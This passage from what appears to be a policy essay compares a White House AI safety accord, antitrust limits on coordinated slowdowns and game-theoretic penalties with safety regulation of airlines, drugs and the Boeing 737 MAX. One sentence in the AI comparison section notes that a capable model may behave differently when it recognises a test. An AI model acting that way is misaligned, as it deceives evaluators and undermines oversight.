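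The Accord had no deadlines until early December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies then agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

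These dates are an improvement because outsiders can check whether a company has met them. But a company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on time and then ignore the findings. The standards due in January are also internal, so six signatories could adopt six different minimums. The resemblance to INPO ends here, because INPO's inspectors judged every plant by shared standards and a regulator could close a plant.

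The Accord's membership is another weakness. The six signatories do not include any Chinese developer, or Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the Seoul commitments. Nvidia is a signatory, but it mostly sells chips to the others. The Accord gives the six no protection against losing business to an outsider that does less on safety, though it does not oblige them to do less in response.

### Agreements that may be illegal

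Rivals who agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to limit competition among themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating even when it is unfounded. Felstead lists kinds of cooperation including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreed pause carries much more legal risk than sharing safety tests, because it holds back a product that customers want, whereas companies that share tests can still compete as hard as before.

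A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that a group of competitors could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The case concerned bidding rather than safety standards themselves, and American courts have often accepted standards that an industry sets through a fair process. But AI companies would make a similar argument to the engineers' in defending an agreed slowdown.

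Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the companies on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each responded favourably in public. They argue that a slowdown would give customers less for their money. The suit may fail, because public statements of support are far from a deal with agreed terms, but it shows that such statements can be enough to prompt a lawsuit.

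Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. The government reacted coolly. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes the personal opinion of Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for new rules. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that it would make it harder for new competitors to enter. The administration has nevertheless brought the same companies together under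 the Accord. Ferguson, as a vice chairman of the task force, attended the December meeting that set the deadlines.

People outside the government disagree about whether companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks without it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and one option was that current law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. That is plausible for testing and incident reports but much less certain for limits on speed, where companies cooperate by slowing down.

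### What a law adds to a promise

A law can give each company a reason to expect that the others will comply. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, that may be all they need, since each company prefers to pace as long as its rival does. A law would then help companies do what they already want, so few would try to evade it. An agreement with trusted outside evaluators could provide the same assurance, but a company can dismiss an evaluator it has hired voluntarily. When the danger is too low for the companies to want restraint at all, assurance about their rivals won't change what they do. The law then has to protect other people from risks the companies would all choose to take, and compliance will depend on enforcement.

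Penalties matter more as the number of companies rises, up to a point. In the repeated game with δ at 0.8, two firms keep their agreement without any penalty. Six firms need an expected penalty of at least 10 for a breach, such as a 50 percent chance of having to pay a fine of 20. Ten firms need 30. The required penalty never exceeds 60, however many firms there are, because a firm that breaks the agreement can take at most 60. An expected penalty of 60 would therefore make the number of competitors irrelevant in this model, which is what supporters of safety floors hope for. A small fine would help six firms, which are already close to cooperating, but would do almost nothing for ten.

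A law can also bind companies that never signed a voluntary agreement. This is probably its clearest advantage over the Accord, since an outsider that cuts corners can take customers from every company that doesn't. But the law doesn't bind companies that fall outside its definitions or jurisdiction.

A statute also lowers the legal risk of cooperating, because companies can each obey it without agreeing on anything with their rivals. They may also ask for the statute together, since American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. Even the subscribers who sued do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A government could also provide legal cover through a waiver, without setting any minimum. But a waiver only permits cooperation,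 so it would still be difficult to hold many rivals to a promise. It could also shelter agreements that have more to do with profits than with safety.

### Whether law weakens voluntary effort

A legal minimum might lead companies to do less than they would have done voluntarily. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into something they could pay for. A developer might likewise treat a legal minimum as all that anyone can expect of it. However, a large company with lawyers and investors is quite different from a parent, and the fine was too small to deter people financially, so the study is stronger evidence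 against trivial penalties than against penalties in general.

Companies also take voluntary measures to prevent legislation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that toxic emissions in the United States fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which made new regulation a more credible threat. On this view, a weak law or a weak promise could be worse than none if it ends the pressure for a strong law. Sacks's satisfaction with the Accord suggests that the agreement could relieve some of the pressure on Congress.

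The repeated game shows how a safety floor could affect a more ambitious private agreement. Suppose six firms promise each other more than the law requires, and this is again worth 10 a year to each. If the agreement collapses, the law still preserves some restraint, so each firm gets 4 a year instead of nothing. Firms therefore lose less from a collapse, which makes the promise harder to keep. But a firm that breaks the agreement can no longer cut its safety work to zero, so it also gains less than 60. If it gains 40, the two effects cancel out, and the firms need the same δ of 0.83 as before. If it gains 50, they need 0.87, and if it gains 30, only 0.77. A floor supports voluntary effort above it when it removes enough of the reward for cutting corners, which a low floor may not do.

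There is little direct evidence from AI so far. Anthropic weakened its promise on training less than two months after California's SB 53 came into force. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because Kaplan gave competition as the reason and SB 53 sets no required level of safety that the company could have retreated to.

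## What airlines and medicines show about competition under mandatory standards

Airlines and drug companies have competed under legal safety standards for decades, so their records offer some evidence on whether such standards limit the harm from additional competitors. The closest thing to an experiment began in 1978, when the United States opened its airlines to competition but kept regulating their safety.

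### Airline deregulation

Before the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, a federal board decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. The act deregulated passenger fares and services (TR News, 2018), but the FAA continued to certify airlines and set rules for pilots, maintenance and equipment.

*Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reports that the number of large jet carriers rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. Flying became safer over the same period. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of the research, found that accidents per million flights were 54 percent lower in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before.

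| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large jet carriers | 60 (1978) | 148 (1985) |
| FAA inspectors per airline | 4 (1978) | 1.5 (1985) |
| Passenger's risk of death, all US domestic jet flights | 1 in 2.5 million (1971–78) | 1 in 7.4 million (1979–86) |
| The same risk on established airlines | – | 1 in 11.8 million (1979–86) |
| The same risk on new airlines | – | 1 in 870,000 (1979–86) |

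But accident rates had been falling long before 1978, as jets replaced propeller planes and air traffic control improved. Rose found that accidents after deregulation stayed close to the trend of 1955 to 1977. Savage, using data up to 1996, found that accidents per flight stopped falling around 1980 and ended up well above the earlier trend. Savage also found, however, that deaths per passenger mile stayed close to their earlier trend until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s.

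Savage thought it a stretch to blame competition for stalled progress in safety, because safety technology had stood still. Airlines still relied heavily on Boeing 727s and DC-9s for domestic flights, and cheap fuel gave them little reason to replace these planes. The causes of accidents are also evidence against blaming competition. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. Instead, according to a study that Rose reviews, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, more than accidents in general.

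The new airlines' record is less reassuring. The death risks in the table imply that they operated about 5 percent of flights in 1979–86 but accounted for about 40 percent of the total death risk. That estimate rests on only three fatal crashes, at 3 of the 19 new airlines. Studies that counted all accidents mostly found newcomers no worse than established carriers. A later group of newcomers did worse. Savage counted 7.6 accidents and incidents per 100,000 flights at new jet airlines in 1991–95, compared with 5.1 at established ones. ValuJet, one of the newcomers, suspended operations in 1996 after one of its planes caught fire and crashed near Miami and reports of poor maintenance emerged.

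The additional airlines also strained the regulator's staff. If the inspector ratios in the table refer to the same carriers, the FAA went from about 240 inspectors in 1978 to 220 in 1985, while the number of airlines more than doubled. The agency admitted that its staff mostly neglected routine inspections while they were certifying new airlines. The written standard stayed the same, but airlines had less reason to fear an inspection. Savage found no sign of this lapse in the accident figures and doubted that anyone would ever know how close the country had come to an accident.

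Savage estimated that airline deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in air travel. These deaths came from new airlines, airlines in financial trouble, and small commuter planes replacing jets on some routes. But cheaper and more frequent flights also led people to fly instead of drive, which saved an estimated 200 to 300 lives a year on the roads.

Deregulation is good evidence that safety can improve under a floor while airlines compete fiercely. It is weaker evidence that the floor was the reason, because the safety rules applied both before and after 1978, and there is no record of the same airlines competing without them. Savage gives other reasons in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* why mainstream airlines have similar safety records. Passengers cannot tell which of them is slightly safer, so an airline gains little by exceeding the norm. But passengers can recognise and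 avoid a notoriously dangerous airline, which discourages airlines from falling far below the norm.

### Profits and accidents

Competition might also weaken safety indirectly, by leaving airlines with less money to spend on it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accident rate with the previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs), allowing for differences such as flight length and airline experience.

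An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42. This difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The result became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years, so it probably does not just reflect good managers improving both profits and safety.

On these figures, competition that cut every airline's margin by 5 points would raise the accident rate by about 5 percent, which is small compared with the 54 percent fall after deregulation. Rose's estimate for fatal accidents is larger, at more than 15 percent, but less precise.

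The link seems to come from the smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect at large ones, although accidents were too rare to establish that size mattered. Incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident, are almost thirty times as common, and data from 1981 to 1986 showed a clear difference by airline size. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized ones. At large airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, perhaps because reporting habits differ.

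One of Rose's explanations is that the FAA watches the largest airlines more closely, which leaves them less freedom to cut safety when money is short. If so, a safety floor protects passengers on financially strained airlines mainly where inspectors enforce it. But large airlines can also borrow more easily in a bad year, which would produce the same pattern even without closer oversight.

Later research gives Rose mixed support. Savage's chapter describes a study by Raghavan and Rhoades of 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002, which again found that higher profits went with fewer accidents. The link was statistically significant for regional airlines but not for major ones. A study of 120 Canadian airlines found that among small carriers, higher margins went with more accidents, and higher maintenance spending went with fewer. A high margin can therefore mean that an airline is saving on maintenance,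 which would hide some of the harm that financial pressure does.

*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, from BYU News, describes a study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal. Airlines just short of a target may trim safety spending to reach it, so even a profitable company can come under pressure.

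### Commuter airlines and the single standard

Commuter airlines allow a comparison between stricter and weaker rules, which would reveal more about the effect of the floor itself. For decades, scheduled planes with 30 seats or fewer flew under rules called Part 135, while larger planes flew under Part 121, which was stricter in some ways. Moore (1995), in *Commuter and Large Air Carriers*, traces the difference to the 1960s, when commuter airlines were a small part of the industry. Savage calculated that by the late 1970s, flying with a commuter airline was at least six times as risky as flying on a large jet.

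In 1978 the FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines on pilot qualifications, training and maintenance, and listed the minimum equipment a plane had to carry. Rose's review reports that passenger deaths per million boardings on commuter airlines fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Commuter airlines were expanding rapidly at the time, so their safety improved while competition was increasing and legal safety standards were becoming stricter.

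Supporters of safety floors would predict that improvement, but the planes changed too. Piston-engined aircraft made up about three quarters of the commuter fleet in 1978 and a quarter in 1994, as airlines moved to larger and more reliable turboprops. Savage considers this the main reason for the improvement. Some commuter airlines had also been safe under the weaker rules. Those in the Allegheny network matched the safety record of the large jets between 1970 and 1980, when commuters as a group were far behind.

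The gap had narrowed by the mid-1990s but had not closed. From 1992 to 1996, planes under the commuter rules had 1.06 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.34 under the stricter rules. In March 1995, after a cluster of crashes, the FAA (1995) proposed moving many commuter flights to the large carriers' standard. It maintained that the two sets of rules provided comparable safety and differed because they covered different kinds of planes and operations.

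Regional airlines tried to weaken the plan, which affected 95 of them, according to the journalist Ramon Lopez. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, objected that accidents sometimes cluster by chance and that the FAA was setting a dangerous precedent by responding to one cluster. Accidents are so rare that this is a fair concern about any rule that follows a few disasters, but the long-standing gap in fatal accidents was better evidence for the change than the cluster was.

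The FAA's final rule, *Commuter Operations and General Certification and Operations Requirements*, issued in December 1995, placed scheduled passenger flights in planes with 10 to 30 seats under Part 121. FlightGlobal reported that many regional airlines now needed weather radar, safety officers, certified dispatchers and standard de-icing procedures. The FAA compromised on some equipment and gave airlines longer to comply with parts of the rule. It also dropped some of the proposed performance requirements. The Department of Transportation defended that decision by saying the rule as a whole would still make flying significantly safer. A companion rule required commuter crews to have the same training as crews on larger planes.

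Flying kept getting safer. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Safety* counts 30 fatal accidents involving US airlines in the 1990s and nine in a later ten-year period. These figures cover the whole industry, which also adopted better systems to warn pilots of high ground and other aircraft, so the single standard explains at most part of the fall.

Common safety rules did not remove every difference between large and small airlines. In 2009, a turboprop flown by the regional airline Colgan Air for Continental crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The investigation raised concerns about the experience and fatigue of regional pilots, and Congress then required new co-pilots to have far more flying hours. Both airlines had been under the same rules, but the rules still let airlines save money on crews.

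### Why drug companies cannot skip trials

Medicines face a release standard. In the United States, a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it.

1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and the FDA has 30 days to object.
2. Phase 1 trials give the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose.
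3. Phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit and common side effects in up to several hundred patients.
4. Phase 3 trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients.
5. The company submits its evidence. FDA scientists analyse the data themselves, and inspectors may visit the factory and trial sites. The agency then approves the drug or explains what is missing.

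According to the advocacy group Doctors for America, the FDA can halt a trial that appears dangerous and continues to monitor a drug after approval.

Without an approval law, a company that skipped three years of Phase 3 trials on a drug that would earn $500 million a year could make $1.5 billion before a rival that ran them could start selling. Under the law, skipping the trials earns the company nothing because it can't sell the drug. This is equally true with one rival or ten, so drug approval is the clearest case of a safety floor that removes the reward for skipping safety work.

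The trials also protect patients from honest mistakes. In *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017), the FDA described products that had looked promising in Phase 2. In Phase 3, 14 of them failed to show that they worked, one failed to show that it was safe, and seven failed to show either. The companies had believed in these products enough to pay for large trials.

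Drug companies still compete, but they do so by choosing better compounds, recruiting patients faster and submitting their evidence sooner. The expense of approval also keeps some companies out, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the standard from the effect of having fewer rivals.

### Pressure on the regulator

When no company can sell a drug without approval, the pressure for speed shifts to the agency that approves drugs. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for agreeing to deadlines. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Missing the targets could endanger the fees. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter says that investors, financial analysts and patient groups also start to press the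 agency as a deadline approaches.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. The agency approved 97 in the last two months before a deadline. Of these, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, compared with 3 percent of the others.

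The FDA disputed the figures. In KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Janet Woodcock, then the agency's head of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready. Another official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That does not fit the study's count of 97 out of 313.

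Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA's records also had errors. KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* that the corrected rates were 15 percent for 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent for 226 others. Drugs approved near a deadline therefore had three times the risk of the others, down from more than four times.

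A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), showed that deadlines had changed when the FDA made its decisions. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. No similar jump occurred before the deadlines existed. Drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

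Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study also contained data errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had an interest in the result. The objection is still serious, because the original finding depended on 21 drugs with safety problems and a few corrections had already weakened it considerably. There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but whether this harms patients is unsettled.

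The fees did help with the problem the FAA had faced when its industry grew. Staff at the FDA's drug centre increased from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and new applicants brought in money for their own reviews. An AI regulator that charged similar fees could keep up with new developers, but it would depend on the companies for part of its budget.

### Easier approval and cheaper production

Competition also affects how much evidence a company needs. Since 1992, the FDA has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses. A company can show that its drug affects an early sign, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It can then sell the drug while it runs further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

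A company that waits for full results can lose years of sales to a rival that uses accelerated approval. Patients may gain from the speed, but some pay for drugs that are never shown to help. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way more than five years earlier. Follow-up trials had shown a clinical benefit in 43 percent of them. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require that the follow-up trial be under way before approval.

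Generic medicines, the cheaper copies that other companies may make once patents expire, compete almost entirely on price. In *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, FDA economists Conrad and Lutter (2019) found that prices fall by about 39 percent with one generic producer, 54 percent with two and more than 95 percent with six or more. Every producer must follow the same manufacturing rules, but a pharmacist cannot tell from a tablet how well its factory is run. A company that pays for better equipment or cleaner production lines therefore struggles to charge more for its medicines.

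Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, compared generics made in India with equivalent ones made in the United States. The Indian products had 54 percent more reports of serious harm, such as hospitalisation or death. The difference came mainly from older drugs, where price competition has had the longest time to push down costs. The researchers could not observe conditions inside the factories, so the role of competition is an inference, though a plausible one.

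Enforcement can become harder as profits shrink, because price competition can drive out so many producers that a regulator hesitates to close one of the few that remain. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found shredded quality records at a factory of Intas, an Indian company that made about half of the cisplatin, a common cancer drug, used in the United States. Intas stopped production, and hospitals had to ration the drug in 2023. The approval system prevents companies from selling untested drugs, but it is much less effective at maintaining manufacturing quality, which customers cannot see and few will pay for.

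### The vaccine makers' pledge

In one case, rival drug companies publicly defended the standard that bound them. In the summer of 2020, President Trump suggested that a COVID-19 vaccine could be ready by the 3 November election, and many people feared that the FDA would approve one too soon. On 8 September, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed a joint pledge. They promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after their vaccine had been shown to be safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial that met the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA.

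In October, the FDA made the standard more precise by asking for a median of two months of safety data after the final dose. Pfizer, which had hoped for results that month, announced that it would not apply until late November. It applied on 20 November and received authorisation on 11 December. Moderna received authorisation for its vaccine a week later.

Nine companies is a large group for a voluntary promise, but each had very little to gain by breaking this one. An early application would have become public, and the FDA's scientists would probably have opposed it. The US government had also ordered vaccines from several companies in advance, so a company could still earn good money by finishing second. And if any company had released a harmful vaccine, people might have refused the others' vaccines too.

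The pledge was also easy to make, because the signatories were already running or planning Phase 3 trials, and it may not have changed any company's plans. Its main value was probably political. If a government had wanted to lower the standard, no leading company would have been ready to take advantage of the change. AI companies would find such a pledge harder to make today. The signatories of the White House Accord could not promise to wait for the equivalent of a Phase 3 trial, because no regulator has defined one.

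### How far the comparison with AI goes

Regulators of aircraft and medicines mostly know which dangers to look for. Ice on wings, worn engine parts and tired pilots have caused crashes, and rules can address each. Drug reviewers know which organs a toxic drug tends to damage. But for the worst dangers of AI, such as losing control of a system, regulators have to write tests for events that have not yet happened on a large scale. Aircraft certification has had similar trouble with unfamiliar designs, most notably Boeing's 737 MAX.

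Results are also easier to measure in these industries than in AI. In the early 1980s, the airlines in Rose's sample had about 3 accidents and 87 reported incidents per million flights, which gave the FAA many warnings for each accident. Drug trials have known limits. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, it probably affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. Testers can run an AI model 3,000 times too, but the result is weak evidence of what it would do in situations they did not think of, and a capable model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Testing a model can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

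AI models also change faster than aircraft or drugs. The Boeing 727 and DC-9 had been flying for about thirty years when Savage wrote, so the FAA had a long record of their faults. A drug does not change after approval, and its patent usually protects the company's sales for years. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a developer could have a better model before a ten-month review of the previous one ended. AI companies would therefore lose more by waiting than drug companies do, and would press harder for exceptions.

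Most victims of a plane crash or a bad drug are customers of the company responsible. They or their families can sue, other customers can switch to a competitor, and an airline also loses its plane. These pressures reinforce the minimum safety standards set by law in both industries. As in Tsoy's model, they would also push AI companies to fix everyday failures but would do little to prevent a catastrophe that mostly hurt people outside the market.

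The number of companies also affects total risk differently in AI than in aviation. If 148 airlines divide up the flights that 60 equally careful airlines used to operate, the expected number of crashes stays the same, because it depends on the number of flights. Each new AI developer trains its own models, so total risk can rise even under a safety floor as effective as the airlines' has been.

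## How competition weakened the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner, like a drug, has to meet a release standard. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with federal safety rules, and the FAA must approve it before airlines can carry passengers in it. In March 2017 the FAA approved the first model of the Boeing 737 MAX, an update of a plane from the 1960s. Two of these planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

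The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republican members called it partisan. But it draws heavily on Boeing's records, and other official investigations support its central finding that the FAA did not properly understand a dangerous piece of software.

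### The race with Airbus

In December 2010, Airbus, Boeing's only large rival, launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought the right answer was probably an entirely new small plane, which might arrive towards the end of the decade.

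That spring, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. American had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade. Boeing abandoned the new design and decided to update the 737, which would be quicker and, by one analyst's estimate, cost about $3 billion instead of $10 billion. In July 2011, American ordered 260 Airbus planes and pledged to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them the updated 737.

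Updating the old plane also let Boeing promise airlines that their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Simulator sessions are expensive, and some airlines had no suitable simulators. Boeing made this promise in a press release in July 2014, two years before the FAA decided what training to require.

Boeing had a financial stake in that decision. Under a contract from December 2011, it would have to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191 planes, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

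The training promise affected the design. In 2013, an engineer suggested adding a second, computer-based measure of airspeed, which Boeing's 787 already had. Managers refused because it would cost money and might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Senior managers also kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

### What the software did

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

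The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. Federal rules prohibited designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Boeing classified an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Under that classification, the rules allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

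Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It found no record of sharing them with the FAA and said it was not required to share them.

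MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing originally designed it for high speeds, but in March 2016 managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds, to meet FAA requirements on how a plane behaves near a stall. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on each movement from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor or another part failed.

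The MAX's chief engineer, who approved the change, later told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had responded so slowly.

### What the regulator knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and Boeing described the software as new in some of the documents it gave the agency. But in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

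On 30 March 2016, hours after the managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the stronger version. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it thought would take about two hours. Pilots began flying the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed.

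Boeing also obtained an exception from a newer safety rule. In 2012 the FAA classed the MAX as a significant change from earlier 737s, so the plane had to meet current rules unless Boeing could justify an exception. One of those rules required an alerting system to help pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first, and every other airliner Boeing was selling had one.

In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing staff warned that complying would put the budget and schedule at risk and increase pilot training. They proposed arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain, and asked finance staff for help on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception. Some experts believe a modern alerting system could have reduced cockpit confusion during both crashes.

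The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had followed its process for updated planes. The process worked for individual changes but did not adequately assess how they would work together, so Boeing could satisfy the written rules with an unsafe plane.

### How delegated certification works

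Under delegated certification, the FAA relies on a manufacturer's own employees for much of the checking.

1. The FAA authorises a unit inside the company to act on its behalf.
2. Engineers in the unit, called authorized representatives when Boeing was developing the MAX, check whether designs meet federal rules. They remain employees of the company.
3. The FAA is supposed to concentrate on new or safety-critical features, review the unit's work according to the risk, and issue the final certificate.

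Delegating certification work to manufacturers makes sense because their engineers know their planes better than anyone else does, and the FAA could not hire enough specialists to check every part. The FAA has delegated work in some form for more than 50 years, and other countries do so too. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

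The arrangement depends on the FAA choosing the right work to keep. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to figures the House committee took from a timeline by the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2020). The FAA had planned to keep approval of the stabiliser's safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it delegated that to Boeing's unit as well.

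Commercial pressure could then affect the people doing the checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even so, one representative asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and after a test flight in June 2016 another raised the danger of faulty readings. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately if the readings were faulty.

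The committee found no evidence that the representatives passed these concerns to the FAA. At least four of them also knew about the slow response in the simulator and did not report it. In 2017, another representative agreed to let Boeing wait until 2020 to fix an alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX planes. Some of these failures to report did not break FAA rules, so stricter enforcement would not have been enough.

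The FAA itself also came under pressure. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. Bringing all certification work back into the agency would not have solved that problem.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. The captain did not mention this step in the maintenance log. The next day the same plane flew with a different crew, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

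In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

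### Competition and the other explanations

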